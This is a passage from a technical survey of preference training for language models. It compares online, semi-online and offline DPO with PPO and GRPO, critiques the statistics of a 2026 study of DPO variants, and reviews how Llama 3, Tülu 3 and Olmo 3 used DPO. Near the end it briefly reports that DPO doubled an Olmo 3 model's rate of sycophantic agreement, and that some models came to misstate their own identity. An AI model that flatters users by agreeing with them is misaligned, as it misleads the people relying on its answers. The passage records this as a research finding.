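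The results with reversed labels show that online training depends heavily on the accuracy of its preference model. When 45% of the labels are reversed, they contain almost no information, and the preference model learns little from them. Iterative DPO repeatedly trains the policy on that model's bad judgments of the policy's own responses, and its win rate falls far below that of offline DPO.

Zhang and colleagues also found some support for the idea that preference models learn simpler rules. When they trained on random labels, a policy could memorize them completely, but a preference model built on the same network could not.

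### From iterative to fully online DPO

Methods that add fresh responses to DPO differ mainly in how often they update the model that generates them. Iterative DPO updates it between a few long rounds of training, while fully online DPO updates it after every training step.

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple online version. At each step, the current policy writes two responses to a prompt, another language model chooses the better one, and the policy trains on the pair with the DPO loss. The losses from IPO and SLiC-HF also work. Developers don't need to train a reward model, and they can change what counts as a good response by rewriting the judge's instructions. The paper reports that human evaluators preferred the results to those of both offline methods and RLHF on several tasks. But some of the improvement may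 come from the judge's knowledge of what makes a good response rather than from fresh samples.

*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) moves even further from RL. An AI judge gives each fresh response a numerical score, and the policy learns through SFT that gives more weight to better responses. The paper reports better results than both online AI feedback and online RLHF.

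Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), at Meta and New York University, ran the most direct test of how fresh the responses must be. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied how many updates passed before the model generating responses received the latest weights. They call the settings between offline and online "semi-online". Even the offline runs used responses from the starting model, and their scores came from the same source as in the online runs, so this comparison isolates freshness better than most.

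The researchers trained separate models for math and chat. For math, a program checked final answers against known solutions, and each pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect response. For chat, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair. Math500 and NuminaMath are sets of math problems. The chat benchmarks were AlpacaEval 2, judged by an older version of GPT-4, and Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o.

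| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new weights every 5 updates | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, new weights every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
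| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

In math, refreshing the generator's weights every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them after every update. With 64 prompts per update, the policy could train on 6,400 prompts between refreshes. In chat, training with an interval of 100 was too unstable to use. An interval of 10 left the model 7 points behind online DPO on Arena-Hard, though nearly level with it on AlpacaEval 2.

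GRPO had no consistent advantage over online DPO. The two were within the margin of error on math, and each scored higher on one of the chat benchmarks in the table. So for these tasks, the gain over offline DPO came from fresh, scored responses and did not require an RL loss. The test used a single 8-billion-parameter model that had already been post-trained, with answers limited to 2,048 tokens, so the result may not apply to models that reason at much greater length.

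Two details complicate the comparison. The online and semi-online math runs updated the reference model along with the generator, while offline DPO kept it frozen. That could have contributed to their lead in math, but the gap was larger in chat, where all runs kept the reference model frozen. In chat, the policies learned to write longer responses, which the reward model tended to overrate. Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for length when choosing checkpoints, and AlpacaEval 2 also adjusts for it, but some of the 30-point gain on that benchmark may still reflect the reward model's biases.

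### How much ease survives

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the simplicity of DPO and similar methods to the absence of a reward model and online optimization, both of which online DPO reintroduces.

| Method | When the policy writes new responses | What scores them | Value model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Never | Nothing | No |
| HyPO | At every update | Nothing | No |
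| Iterative DPO | Between rounds | Reward model, AI judge or automatic check | No |
| Semi-online DPO | Throughout, with weights that are several updates old | The same | No |
| Online DPO | At every update | The same | No |
| GRPO | At every update | The same | No |
| PPO | At every update | The same | Yes |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) places online DPO between DPO and PPO in complexity, because it needs a reward model but no value model. Its memory use is much closer to DPO's. By the earlier count, online DPO with a reward model the same size as the policy needs 22 bytes per parameter, compared with 20 for offline DPO and 40 for PPO. Keeping a separate copy of the policy to generate text adds 2 bytes to either online method. If an automatic check supplies the reward, neither method needs to store a reward model.

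However, online DPO loses most of the time savings. Sampling took nearly all the training time in Ai2's PPO runs, so an online DPO run that generated as much text would have been nearly as slow. Online DPO can save time by sampling only two responses per prompt, as Guo and colleagues did, but Swamy and colleagues sampled 25 to get a clear contrast between the best and worst responses. Researchers also can't reuse stored pairs.

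Semi-online training reduces the waiting. The generator keeps the same weights for a whole interval, so many machines can generate responses in parallel while the trainer continues updating. Lanchantin and colleagues don't report how much time this saved. Their system used 32 Nvidia H200 GPUs for training and 8 for generation, with separate programs for the trainer, generator and reward model. It had to send new weights directly from the training GPUs to the generation GPUs.

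Iterative DPO avoids that engineering. A team can generate responses with one existing tool, score them with another, run ordinary DPO, and repeat the sequence two or three times. In the Pythia experiments, this took almost three times as long as offline DPO, a far smaller gap than the one between DPO and PPO at Ai2. Iterative DPO is probably the easiest way for a small laboratory to get some of the benefit of fresh responses.

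The DPO loss also does not guarantee stability in online training. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw runs diverge suddenly, and they reduced the problem by increasing a small optimizer constant that most people leave at its default. In math, online DPO with a frozen reference model produced shorter and shorter answers until performance collapsed. Their training system works with either DPO or GRPO, so once a team has built a similar system, DPO's few lines of code are little reason to choose it over GRPO.

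## The 2026 comparison of post-training losses across model sizes

The comparisons so far each covered a few methods, mostly at a single model size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares eight algorithms on models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and 20 variants of DPO at 1.5 billion. To keep conditions identical, Li wrote software that implements 51 post-training algorithms with the same data handling, training code and evaluation. The study took about 240 runs and 235 hours on H100 GPUs, which Li prices at roughly $705.

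### Eight algorithms at four sizes

Every run started from a Qwen 2.5 model that its developer, Alibaba, had already post-trained to follow instructions. The training questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. SFT used the dataset's solutions, the preference methods used pairs of answers that the model had written beforehand, and the RL methods sampled four new answers per question during training. KTO, one of the preference methods, learns from single responses marked good or bad. SGRPO is a version of GRPO. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K's test questions.

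| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO (online RL) | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

At 1.5 billion parameters, online RL leads DPO by 8.9 points and SFT by 3.6. At 7 billion, SimPO moves from last to first, while SFT drops from the best offline method to the worst. Li calls this a complete inversion of the ranking and attributes it to model size.

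SGRPO has no scores in the last two columns because each RL run needed two GPUs, so the inversion involves only SFT and the offline preference methods. We can't infer from it whether online RL would keep its lead at 7 billion parameters.

RL was not reliably better at 1.5 billion parameters either. Two other GRPO variants, GSPO and CISPO, scored 39.6% and 5.2%, and CISPO's score was far below the starting model's. SGRPO also used about eight times as much GPU time as DPO. However, *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) supports an advantage for RL on this kind of task. GRPO scored 8 to 11 points higher than a tuned form of SFT that trains on a model's own successful answers, using the same prompts, even when both methods sampled the same number of answers.

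The differences nearly vanished on other tests. On MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, the five methods that Li tested at 1.5 billion parameters scored between 26.5% and 27.0%. The standard error of each score is about 0.6 points, which is too large to rank the methods. On three benchmarks of general reasoning, every method's average was within 0.3 points of the starting model's. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training.

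### How much of the score was formatting

That conclusion may be right, but it doesn't establish what the models learned from GSM8K. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives much higher scores for the same starting models: 49.6%, 73.2%, 86.7% and 91.6%, from smallest to largest. None of Li's trained models reached the published score of the model it started from. The two teams used different prompts, so their scores are not directly comparable. Still, much of the improvement in Li's study probably came from learning to answer in the way the test required.

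The 3-billion-parameter results are the clearest example. Li's main scores for grade-school math use a strict rule that accepts an answer only in the required format, and the starting model got 10.7% under that rule. It got 62.9% under a flexible rule, which looks for the answer elsewhere in the text. The original SFT run raised the strict score to 18.0% but lowered the flexible score to 44.3%. DPO and SimPO lowered the flexible score further, to 42.9% and 40.6%, so all three methods made the model much worse by that measure.

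Formatting also inflates Li's estimate that model size accounts for about 50 points. Li's scores for the starting models with 3 and 7 billion parameters differ by 65 points, but the models' published scores differ by only 5.

The ranking at 7 billion parameters changes with the scoring rule too:

| Method | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
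| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |

Under flexible scoring, DPO is first and SimPO is next to last. SFT falls from first to last among the offline methods under both scoring rules, so scoring doesn't explain the whole inversion. Li acknowledges the role of formatting and suggests that training without a reference model helps large models learn the format. This would matter to a developer whose software needs answers in a fixed format, but it isn't evidence that SimPO improves reasoning.

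Li trained all the weights of the smaller models but used LoRA for the 7-billion-parameter runs, so the training method changed along with model size. To check whether this mattered, Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model both ways and found almost no difference, but those scores mostly reflect formatting, so they are a poor test. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, and Li used the same one for both, which could explain why SFT barely changed the largest model. The 7-billion-parameter runs also took about 330 minutes each, compared with 12 for LoRA at 3 billion. Size alone can't account for a 27-fold difference, so something else about the training probably differed.

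### Twenty variants of DPO

For the variants, Li trained each loss five times at 1.5 billion parameters, with a different random seed each time. A seed sets the random choices in a run, such as the order of the data. These are some of the results:

| Loss | GSM8K accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.6% | +2.8 | 0.052 |
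| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8% | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

Testing 19 variants against DPO raises the risk that one will appear better by chance. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving 0.0026. No variant beat DPO by that standard, and SimPO was significantly worse. Li advises practitioners to use plain DPO and estimates the effect of the loss function at about one point.

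Li says that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, but the runs were too noisy for that. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Under the kind of calculation that *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) recommends for RL experiments, a variant as noisy as DPO would need a true advantage of nearly 8 points to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected test. A variant with a true advantage of 3 points would pass less than 10% of the time. Detecting a one-point gain would take about 150 seeds per variant, or 3,000 runs in all, which would cost around $2,700 in training at Li's prices.

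Five seeds can also produce false differences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one RL algorithm with identical settings on a simulated robot. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016 for the difference between the groups, which would have passed Li's threshold.

A software bug makes the variant results even harder to interpret. Li found that the training code had ignored the seed when it shuffled the data, and 12 of the 20 variants ended with exactly the same loss in all five runs. Identical training should produce identical models and scores, yet every variant has a reported standard deviation of at least 0.6 points, so it isn't clear what that spread measures.

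After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds each. In those runs, whose scores are in the first table, IPO's worst run beat DPO's best by 2.4 points. Three seeds are few, but this suggests that changing the loss can improve the score by more than one point on this task. The failure to find a winner among the 20 variants suggests that large gains are unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the variants are equivalent.

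### Equal settings or equal tuning

In the main comparison, Li gave all the methods the same learning rate, and the preference methods the same $\beta$ of 0.1. This looks fair, but $\beta$ has a different meaning in each loss. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token, $\bar\ell$, of the two responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\bar\ell(y_c)-\bar\ell(y_r)\,]-\gamma\big)$$

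The target gap between the two averages is $\gamma/\beta$. With Li's $\gamma$ of 0.5, the target is 5, so a typical token in the chosen response would have to be about 150 times as probable as one in the rejected response. In practice, the loss keeps pushing the responses apart however well the policy already separates them. The original paper, *SimPO* (2024), used a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5, and one of its settings for Llama 3 has a target gap of 0.5, which requires a ratio of only about 1.6.

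Li says the variant study used each method's published defaults. But SimPO scored almost the same there as in the main comparison (38.2% against 38.7%), so it probably ran with the same unsuitable settings in both.

The alternative is to tune every method separately. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) did this for eight offline losses in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, trying at least six values of $\beta$ for each loss and usually several learning rates. In their math experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the best $\beta$ was 0.1 for DPO, the same value Li used, and 20 for SimPO. With those settings, DPO scored 83.0% on GSM8K and SimPO 78.9%. SimPO trailed by much less than in Li's runs at 1.5 billion parameters, but it did not take the lead at 7 billion.

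On general chat, the tuned losses fell into two groups. Pairwise losses, such as DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, depend on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Pointwise losses raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's independently. Llama 3.1 8B models trained with the four pairwise losses scored 19.0% to 21.5% on Arena-Hard, while those trained with the four pointwise losses scored 13.5% to 17.3%. Of the 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, this one gave the largest gap. Within the pairwise group, the confidence intervals overlapped. The difference between the groups largely disappeared on easy summaries and with a smaller model.

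These results support Li's advice to use plain DPO, and they rest on a better comparison. But they don't show how much compute separate tuning takes. Gorbatovski and colleagues used about 651 GPU-days, some 66 times as many GPU-hours as Li, though on older hardware. A team with one afternoon would get something closer to the untuned result, so a method that works with default settings is better for that team.

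Tuning can also change the method itself. ORPO and a pointwise loss called ASFT originally combined SFT and preference training in one stage and had no $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave each a separate SFT stage and added a $\beta$. Tuning $\beta$ raised ASFT's win rate on Reddit summaries by 43 points, far more than the differences between the tuned losses. The modified versions are fair evidence of how well these losses can perform, but they lose the convenience of a single stage.

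It is also unclear how much tuning each method should get. The search ranges in the *SimPO* paper allow 48 combinations of settings for SimPO and 12 for DPO, because SimPO has an extra setting and its inventors tried more values. DPO's smaller search may have missed good settings, since Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, found that developers need to tune DPO for each model, dataset and evaluation. The loss on held-out preference pairs is a poor guide to which settings are best, so each combination needs a real benchmark test.

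Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, gave 17 algorithms the same search budget. For each one, the Google-led team picked three settings and tried three values of each, in a study of more than 3,500 runs on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They then measured how often a larger model preferred the results to those of SFT:

| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
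|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO (online) | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

REINFORCE is an older and simpler RL algorithm than PPO. Each win rate comes from only 200 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the judge was correct about 70% of the time. This makes the top three methods hard to rank. The version of DPO tested collected new preferences during training, so its good results don't apply to the offline version that made DPO popular.

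PPO's poor results may be partly due to the hyperparameter search. The team varied only its learning rate, KL penalty and sampling temperature, leaving most of its many settings untested. Giving each method the same number of trials favors those with few settings to get right. This is a fair way to measure ease of implementation, but a poor way to measure a performance ceiling.

### The GAN comparison

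Li compares the results for DPO variants with an earlier study of image generators. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two models against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. By 2017, researchers had proposed many alternatives to the original GAN losses, often claiming better results. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) tested seven losses on four image datasets, using the same network architecture for all but one of the losses.

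The team tried 100 randomly chosen settings for each loss on each dataset. In a second test, they tried only 50, from narrower ranges that had worked on one of the datasets. They retrained the best configurations 50 times with different seeds and concluded that no loss consistently beat the original "non-saturating" one. Most could reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts.

The paper's own table leaves some doubt about whether the losses are equal. It measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. One alternative, the Wasserstein loss, had a lower average distance than the original loss on all four datasets. The difference was only 0.1 on handwritten digits, but on celebrity faces the Wasserstein loss scored 41.3 and the original 55.0. As with the DPO variants, the evidence against a universal winner is stronger than the evidence that all the losses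 are equal.

Lucic and colleagues plotted the best score that each loss could be expected to reach after a given number of tuning trials, rather than comparing only the best scores. A worse loss with a large tuning budget often beat a better one with a small budget. A similar plot for DPO, SimPO and GRPO, with GPU-hours in place of trials, would show how many GPU-hours each method needs to become useful and where its performance levels off.

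DPO probably attracted so many variants partly because they take little compute to test. Each of Li's variant runs took less than half an hour on one GPU. If 20 teams each try a change that has no real effect, and each compares a single run with a single run of DPO, about ten will see an improvement by luck. If only those ten publish, the literature will contain ten apparently successful variants.

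But researchers also produce variants of methods that are hard to use. *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic et al., 2018) calls GAN training "notoriously challenging" and attributes the "plethora" of losses to practical success and the lack of a good measure of failure. GRPO also has a growing number of variants, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes as GRPO with one or two of five parts replaced. One variant uses the median reward of a group of answers instead of the mean. Researchers probably produce variants of a method when many people use it, its parts are easy to swap and the usual tests are too noisy to reject a useless change. If runs are also cheap, they try more changes.

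Some variants address a practical problem instead. *ξ-DPO* (2026) starts from the difficulty of choosing $\beta$ for SimPO. A loss that needed less tuning would be useful even if its performance ceiling were no higher. If most of the other variants brought no real gain, DPO's ease of implementation did lead researchers to spend some time unproductively. It is harder to know whether they would otherwise have worked on RL, better data or variants of something else.

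## Llama 3, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3: why well-funded teams used DPO

Teams with plenty of money and engineers have also used DPO, so a shortage of either can't fully explain its popularity. Meta used it for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 2024, and Ai2 used it for Tülu 3 later that year and for Olmo 3 in 2025. Ai2 is a nonprofit with far less money than Meta, but it had a working PPO system before it built Tülu 3, and it trained Olmo 3 on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs.

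### Llama 3: DPO in place of PPO

Meta already knew how to run PPO. In 2023, it trained a series of chat models from Llama 2 as new batches of human preference labels arrived. According to *Llama 2* (2023), it used only rejection sampling up to the fourth version. In this method, a model generates many responses to each prompt, a reward model selects the best, and the developer runs SFT on the selected responses. After the fourth version, Meta applied PPO on top of the rejection-sampled model.

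For Llama 3, Meta kept rejection sampling and replaced PPO with DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training. In each round, annotators chose the better of two responses from different models and rated how much better it was. They could then edit it to improve it. Meta trained a reward model on all the preference data so far, leaving out pairs of similar quality. The best recent chat model then wrote 10 to 30 responses per prompt, and the reward model picked one. Meta fine-tuned the pretrained model on these responses and other data, ran DPO, and averaged the weights of several versions. The resulting models wrote responses for the next round.

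Llama 3's DPO stage mainly used the newest preference labels, which covered responses from the best models of earlier rounds. This made it close to iterative DPO with human-labelled pairs, and it lacked much of what had made DPO easy for the Zephyr team.

Meta also changed the loss in two ways. First, it left out formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a response, after seeing models repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected response, so DPO pushes their probability up and down at the same time. Second, Meta added the SFT loss on the chosen response, with a weight of 0.2, to keep that response's probability from falling. In the earlier example, policies A and B had the same DPO loss, but the extra term favors A, which is much more likely to write the chosen response.

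Meta also tried PPO and reports that DPO needed less compute on its large models and gave better results, especially on tests of instruction following such as IFEval. Meta gave no scores or PPO settings, so this is weak evidence about either method's ceiling. The result is consistent with Ai2's 2024 comparison, in which PPO did better on chat but worse on IFEval.

The remark about compute is easier to check, using the earlier count of 20 bytes per parameter for DPO and 40 for PPO. A 405-billion-parameter policy needs about 8 terabytes of memory with DPO, and about 16 with PPO if the reward and value models are as large as the policy. Holding the models alone would take roughly 100 H100 GPUs for DPO and 200 for PPO, and Meta ran the process six times. Rich companies can afford PPO, but they also train larger models, so DPO still saves them a great deal.

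### Tülu 3: another comparison with PPO

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at Ai2 post-trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then DPO, then RL. The team compared preference-training methods twice, first using UltraFeedback and an early SFT model that averaged 55.7 on the team's benchmarks.

| Method | Settings tried | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
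| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8 | 54.1 | 57.3 |

Length-normalized DPO divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, so that long responses don't dominate the loss. It was the only method to improve on the SFT model, and Ai2 adopted it. But that improvement came from its best run. On average it scored about a point below PPO, and one setting lowered the model's score by almost 9 points. As in the earlier calculation about low-compute runs, having more tries (six against PPO's two) helped the method with the lower average win, so part of its lead may be luck.

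The second comparison came later in development and used a better mix of preference data. Lambert and colleagues trained one reward model on the same preference pairs as DPO, then ran PPO on the same prompts with several KL penalties and learning-rate schedules. PPO's average scores stayed slightly below DPO's. A PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines, and a DPO run took about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time.

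Lambert and colleagues chose DPO for Tülu 3 because it "seems more economical", not because they had concluded it was the stronger method. They had not tuned the reward model, and they thought that more tuning or compute might well improve PPO. However, a reward model's score on its own benchmarks does not reliably predict how well PPO will do with it, so testing each attempt to improve it would have required another expensive PPO run. The difficulty of writing PPO code can't have been the reason, because the team used PPO for the next stage of the same recipe.

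### DPO before RL with verifiable rewards

That next stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tülu 3* introduced. RLVR keeps the usual objective, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A response earned 10 points if it passed the check and 0 otherwise. The roughly 30,000 prompts came from two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MATH, and from instructions with constraints that a program can check.

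In Tülu 3, DPO replaced PPO for learning from preferences and prepared the model for RL on tasks with checkable answers. Its performance ceiling matters most for learning from preferences. When DPO is used to prepare a model for RL, the main question is whether the model ends up better after RL than it would have without DPO.

Lambert and colleagues tested this on GSM8K by starting RLVR from an SFT model and from the DPO model trained from it. Both reached the same reward on the training problems, but the SFT model had to move further from its starting point. A stronger starting model also usually scored better on test problems. DPO could improve general chat too, which RLVR's automatic checks could not score.

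The next table shows the average score after each stage and the approximate compute in H100 GPU-hours. The 405-billion-parameter model's scores come from a slightly different set of tests.

| Model size | SFT | DPO | RLVR | DPO GPU-hours | RLVR GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 80 | 520 |
| 70 billion | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 1,216 | 2,880 |
| 405 billion | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 | – | 11,776 |

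At the two smaller sizes, DPO produced nearly all of the improvement using less than half of the compute. The averages somewhat understate RLVR's effect, because it targeted only three of the benchmarks. It raised the smallest model's GSM8K score from 84.3% to 87.6%. In the largest model, DPO lowered the MATH score from 63.4% to 59.9%, and RLVR then raised it to 67.3%. The flat result at 70 billion parameters is also a poor guide to what RL can do, because the policy barely changed; the KL divergence stayed well below 1 throughout the run.

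Ai2 used the same order for its next models, running RLVR on the best DPO checkpoints, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025).

### Delta learning in Olmo 3

By 2025, many open projects were building reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Most of these projects skipped preference training because people thought it made models more pleasant rather than more capable. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) found it useful once imitating stronger models stopped helping. Their SFT model had already learned from reasoning written by strong models, and further SFT on responses from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, even though Qwen3 32B itself scored 83.2.

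Ettinger and colleagues then used the same responses as the chosen responses in preference pairs. The rejected responses came from Qwen3 0.6B, a tiny model that averaged 35.1. DPO on these pairs raised the average to 72.9. They assumed that the larger model's response was better and had no judge compare the two.

This method rests on the delta learning hypothesis that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than how good either one is. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) gives an example that starts with a Tülu 3 model that solved 76.0% of a set of grade-school math problems. The training data came from two Llama 3 models, a 3-billion-parameter model that solved 75.7% and a 1-billion-parameter model that solved 44.4%.

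| Further training | Math score |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0% |
| SFT on the 3-billion-parameter model's responses | 70.3% |
| SFT on the 1-billion-parameter model's responses | 46.4% |
| DPO, preferring the larger model's responses | 81.5% |

The student improved by training on comparisons between responses from two models that were no better than itself. The DPO loss helps explain how. What the two responses share largely cancels out, so training moves the policy in the direction of their difference, which can take it beyond the better response. SFT instead trains the policy to imitate the better response, including its mistakes.

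Delta learning makes DPO even easier, because a team needs no judge and no samples from its own policy. It seems to conflict with the evidence that preference data works best when some of it comes from the model in training. But the tests above compare delta learning with SFT, so they don't show whether responses from that model would have worked better. Ettinger and colleagues also chose delta learning for a practical reason, which was that the Tülu 3 method needs responses from a varied pool of models, and few reasoning models at the time made their full reasoning public.

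DPO's ease of implementation had limits in practice. Geng and Lambert report that models picked up false identities from the data and introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. They also found that the worse of two SFT models could become much the better one after DPO, so the team could not choose the best model at each stage separately. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a less visible problem in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, whose rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and remained high through RL. Delta-learning pairs raised the rate more than GPT-judged pairs did.

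### Removing the DPO stage

Ettinger and colleagues also tested whether the DPO stage was worth keeping. They ran 1,000 steps of RL on the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, once starting from SFT and once from DPO. Their algorithm was a modified GRPO, with rewards from automatic checks and, for chat, from a language-model judge. These are averages over ten benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before RL | After RL |
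|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

DPO raised the average score by 2.6 points without RL and by 2.2 points when RL followed, so most of its benefit remained. DPO without RL also scored higher than RL without DPO. However, each score comes from a single training run. The variation that Ettinger and colleagues report between repeated evaluations suggests that each average is uncertain by about 0.2 points, and differences between training runs would add to that. About a third of the 2.2-point gain comes from GPQA, a set of hard science questions and the noisiest test in their suite.

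Individual tests suggest the lead might shrink with more RL. Both starting points led to similar scores on a set of math problems that RL targeted directly, and the SFT model nearly caught up on AIME 2025, a harder math competition. DPO's advantage lasted longest on tests that RL did not improve, such as AlpacaEval.

There is also reason to expect a lasting benefit, because after DPO the model was more likely to solve an AIME problem at least once in 32 attempts. RL can only reward a correct answer if the policy sometimes produces one, so even occasional successes give it more correct answers to reinforce.

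Ai2 extended the 32-billion-parameter model's RL training from 750 to 2,300 steps after the first release, and the results show what a much longer run can add. ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles, and IFBench tests whether a model follows unfamiliar, checkable instructions. The last row is a simple average of the 17 published scores.

| Test | SFT | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
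| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Average | 69.7 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 76.3 |

DPO added 2.0 points on average and RL added another 4.6. Scores were still rising when the team ran out of compute, but longer RL also erased DPO's entire gain on AlpacaEval. Nobody ran RL for 2,300 steps starting from the SFT model, so we can't tell how much of DPO's effect on reasoning remained after RL.

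The extension took 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. A DPO run used 64 GPUs for at most 18 hours, roughly a hundredth of the GPU-hours. Adding DPO therefore took little extra compute, even if it only gave RL a better start. RL was also getting easier, as improved software cut the 7-billion-parameter RL run from about 15 days to 6.

In the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, DPO and RL both made a larger difference. The 32-billion-parameter model's average over 20 scores rose from 52.1 after SFT to 61.4 after DPO and 66.2 after RL. DPO added more to the average, but RL added more on hard math, where the AIME 2025 score rose from 8.2 after SFT to 23.3 after DPO and 57.9 after RL.

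### After Olmo 3

Other developers still used offline preference training in late 2025. Lambert lists Nvidia's Nemotron 3, which combined DPO with a related loss in one offline stage on data scored by a reward model. Liquid AI's LFM2 used length-normalized DPO on partly fresh data before a final round of RLVR.

The pattern changed in 2026. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) summarizes six of that year's recipes, including those of DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. All six center on RL or on distillation from specialist models, and the survey lists no DPO stage for any of them. The summaries are brief, however, and some of the specialist models may have been trained with DPO. Smaller projects also skipped DPO. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes applying RLVR directly to SFT models, on the grounds that every training prompt had a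 programmatic check, so no reward model was needed.

In his 2026 course, Lambert calls DPO "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model". He thinks it works well in recipes like Olmo's, which use data from many teacher models, and may help less in cleaner ones. He also thinks most laboratories have the engineers to use methods with higher peak performance. He presents these views as hypotheses.

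Ai2's results support him where DPO is the last step. Tülu 3's largest model averaged 79.6 after DPO, about the same as Meta's own Llama 3.1 (79.0) but below OpenAI's GPT-4o (81.6). RL then raised its average to 80.7. In Olmo 3, RL kept improving reasoning well beyond the level DPO had reached.

Meta compared DPO with RL for learning human preferences, not with RL on checkable answers, so its report that DPO outperformed PPO need not contradict this. Instruction-following results show how much the reward can matter. PPO with a learned reward model did worse than DPO on IFEval at both Meta and Ai2. In Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, DPO lowered the IFEval score from 83.9 to 80.6, and RL with a program that checked whether the model followed instructions raised it to 93.8. DPO was a reasonable substitute for RL in 2024 partly because the rewards then available for general chat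 were poor.

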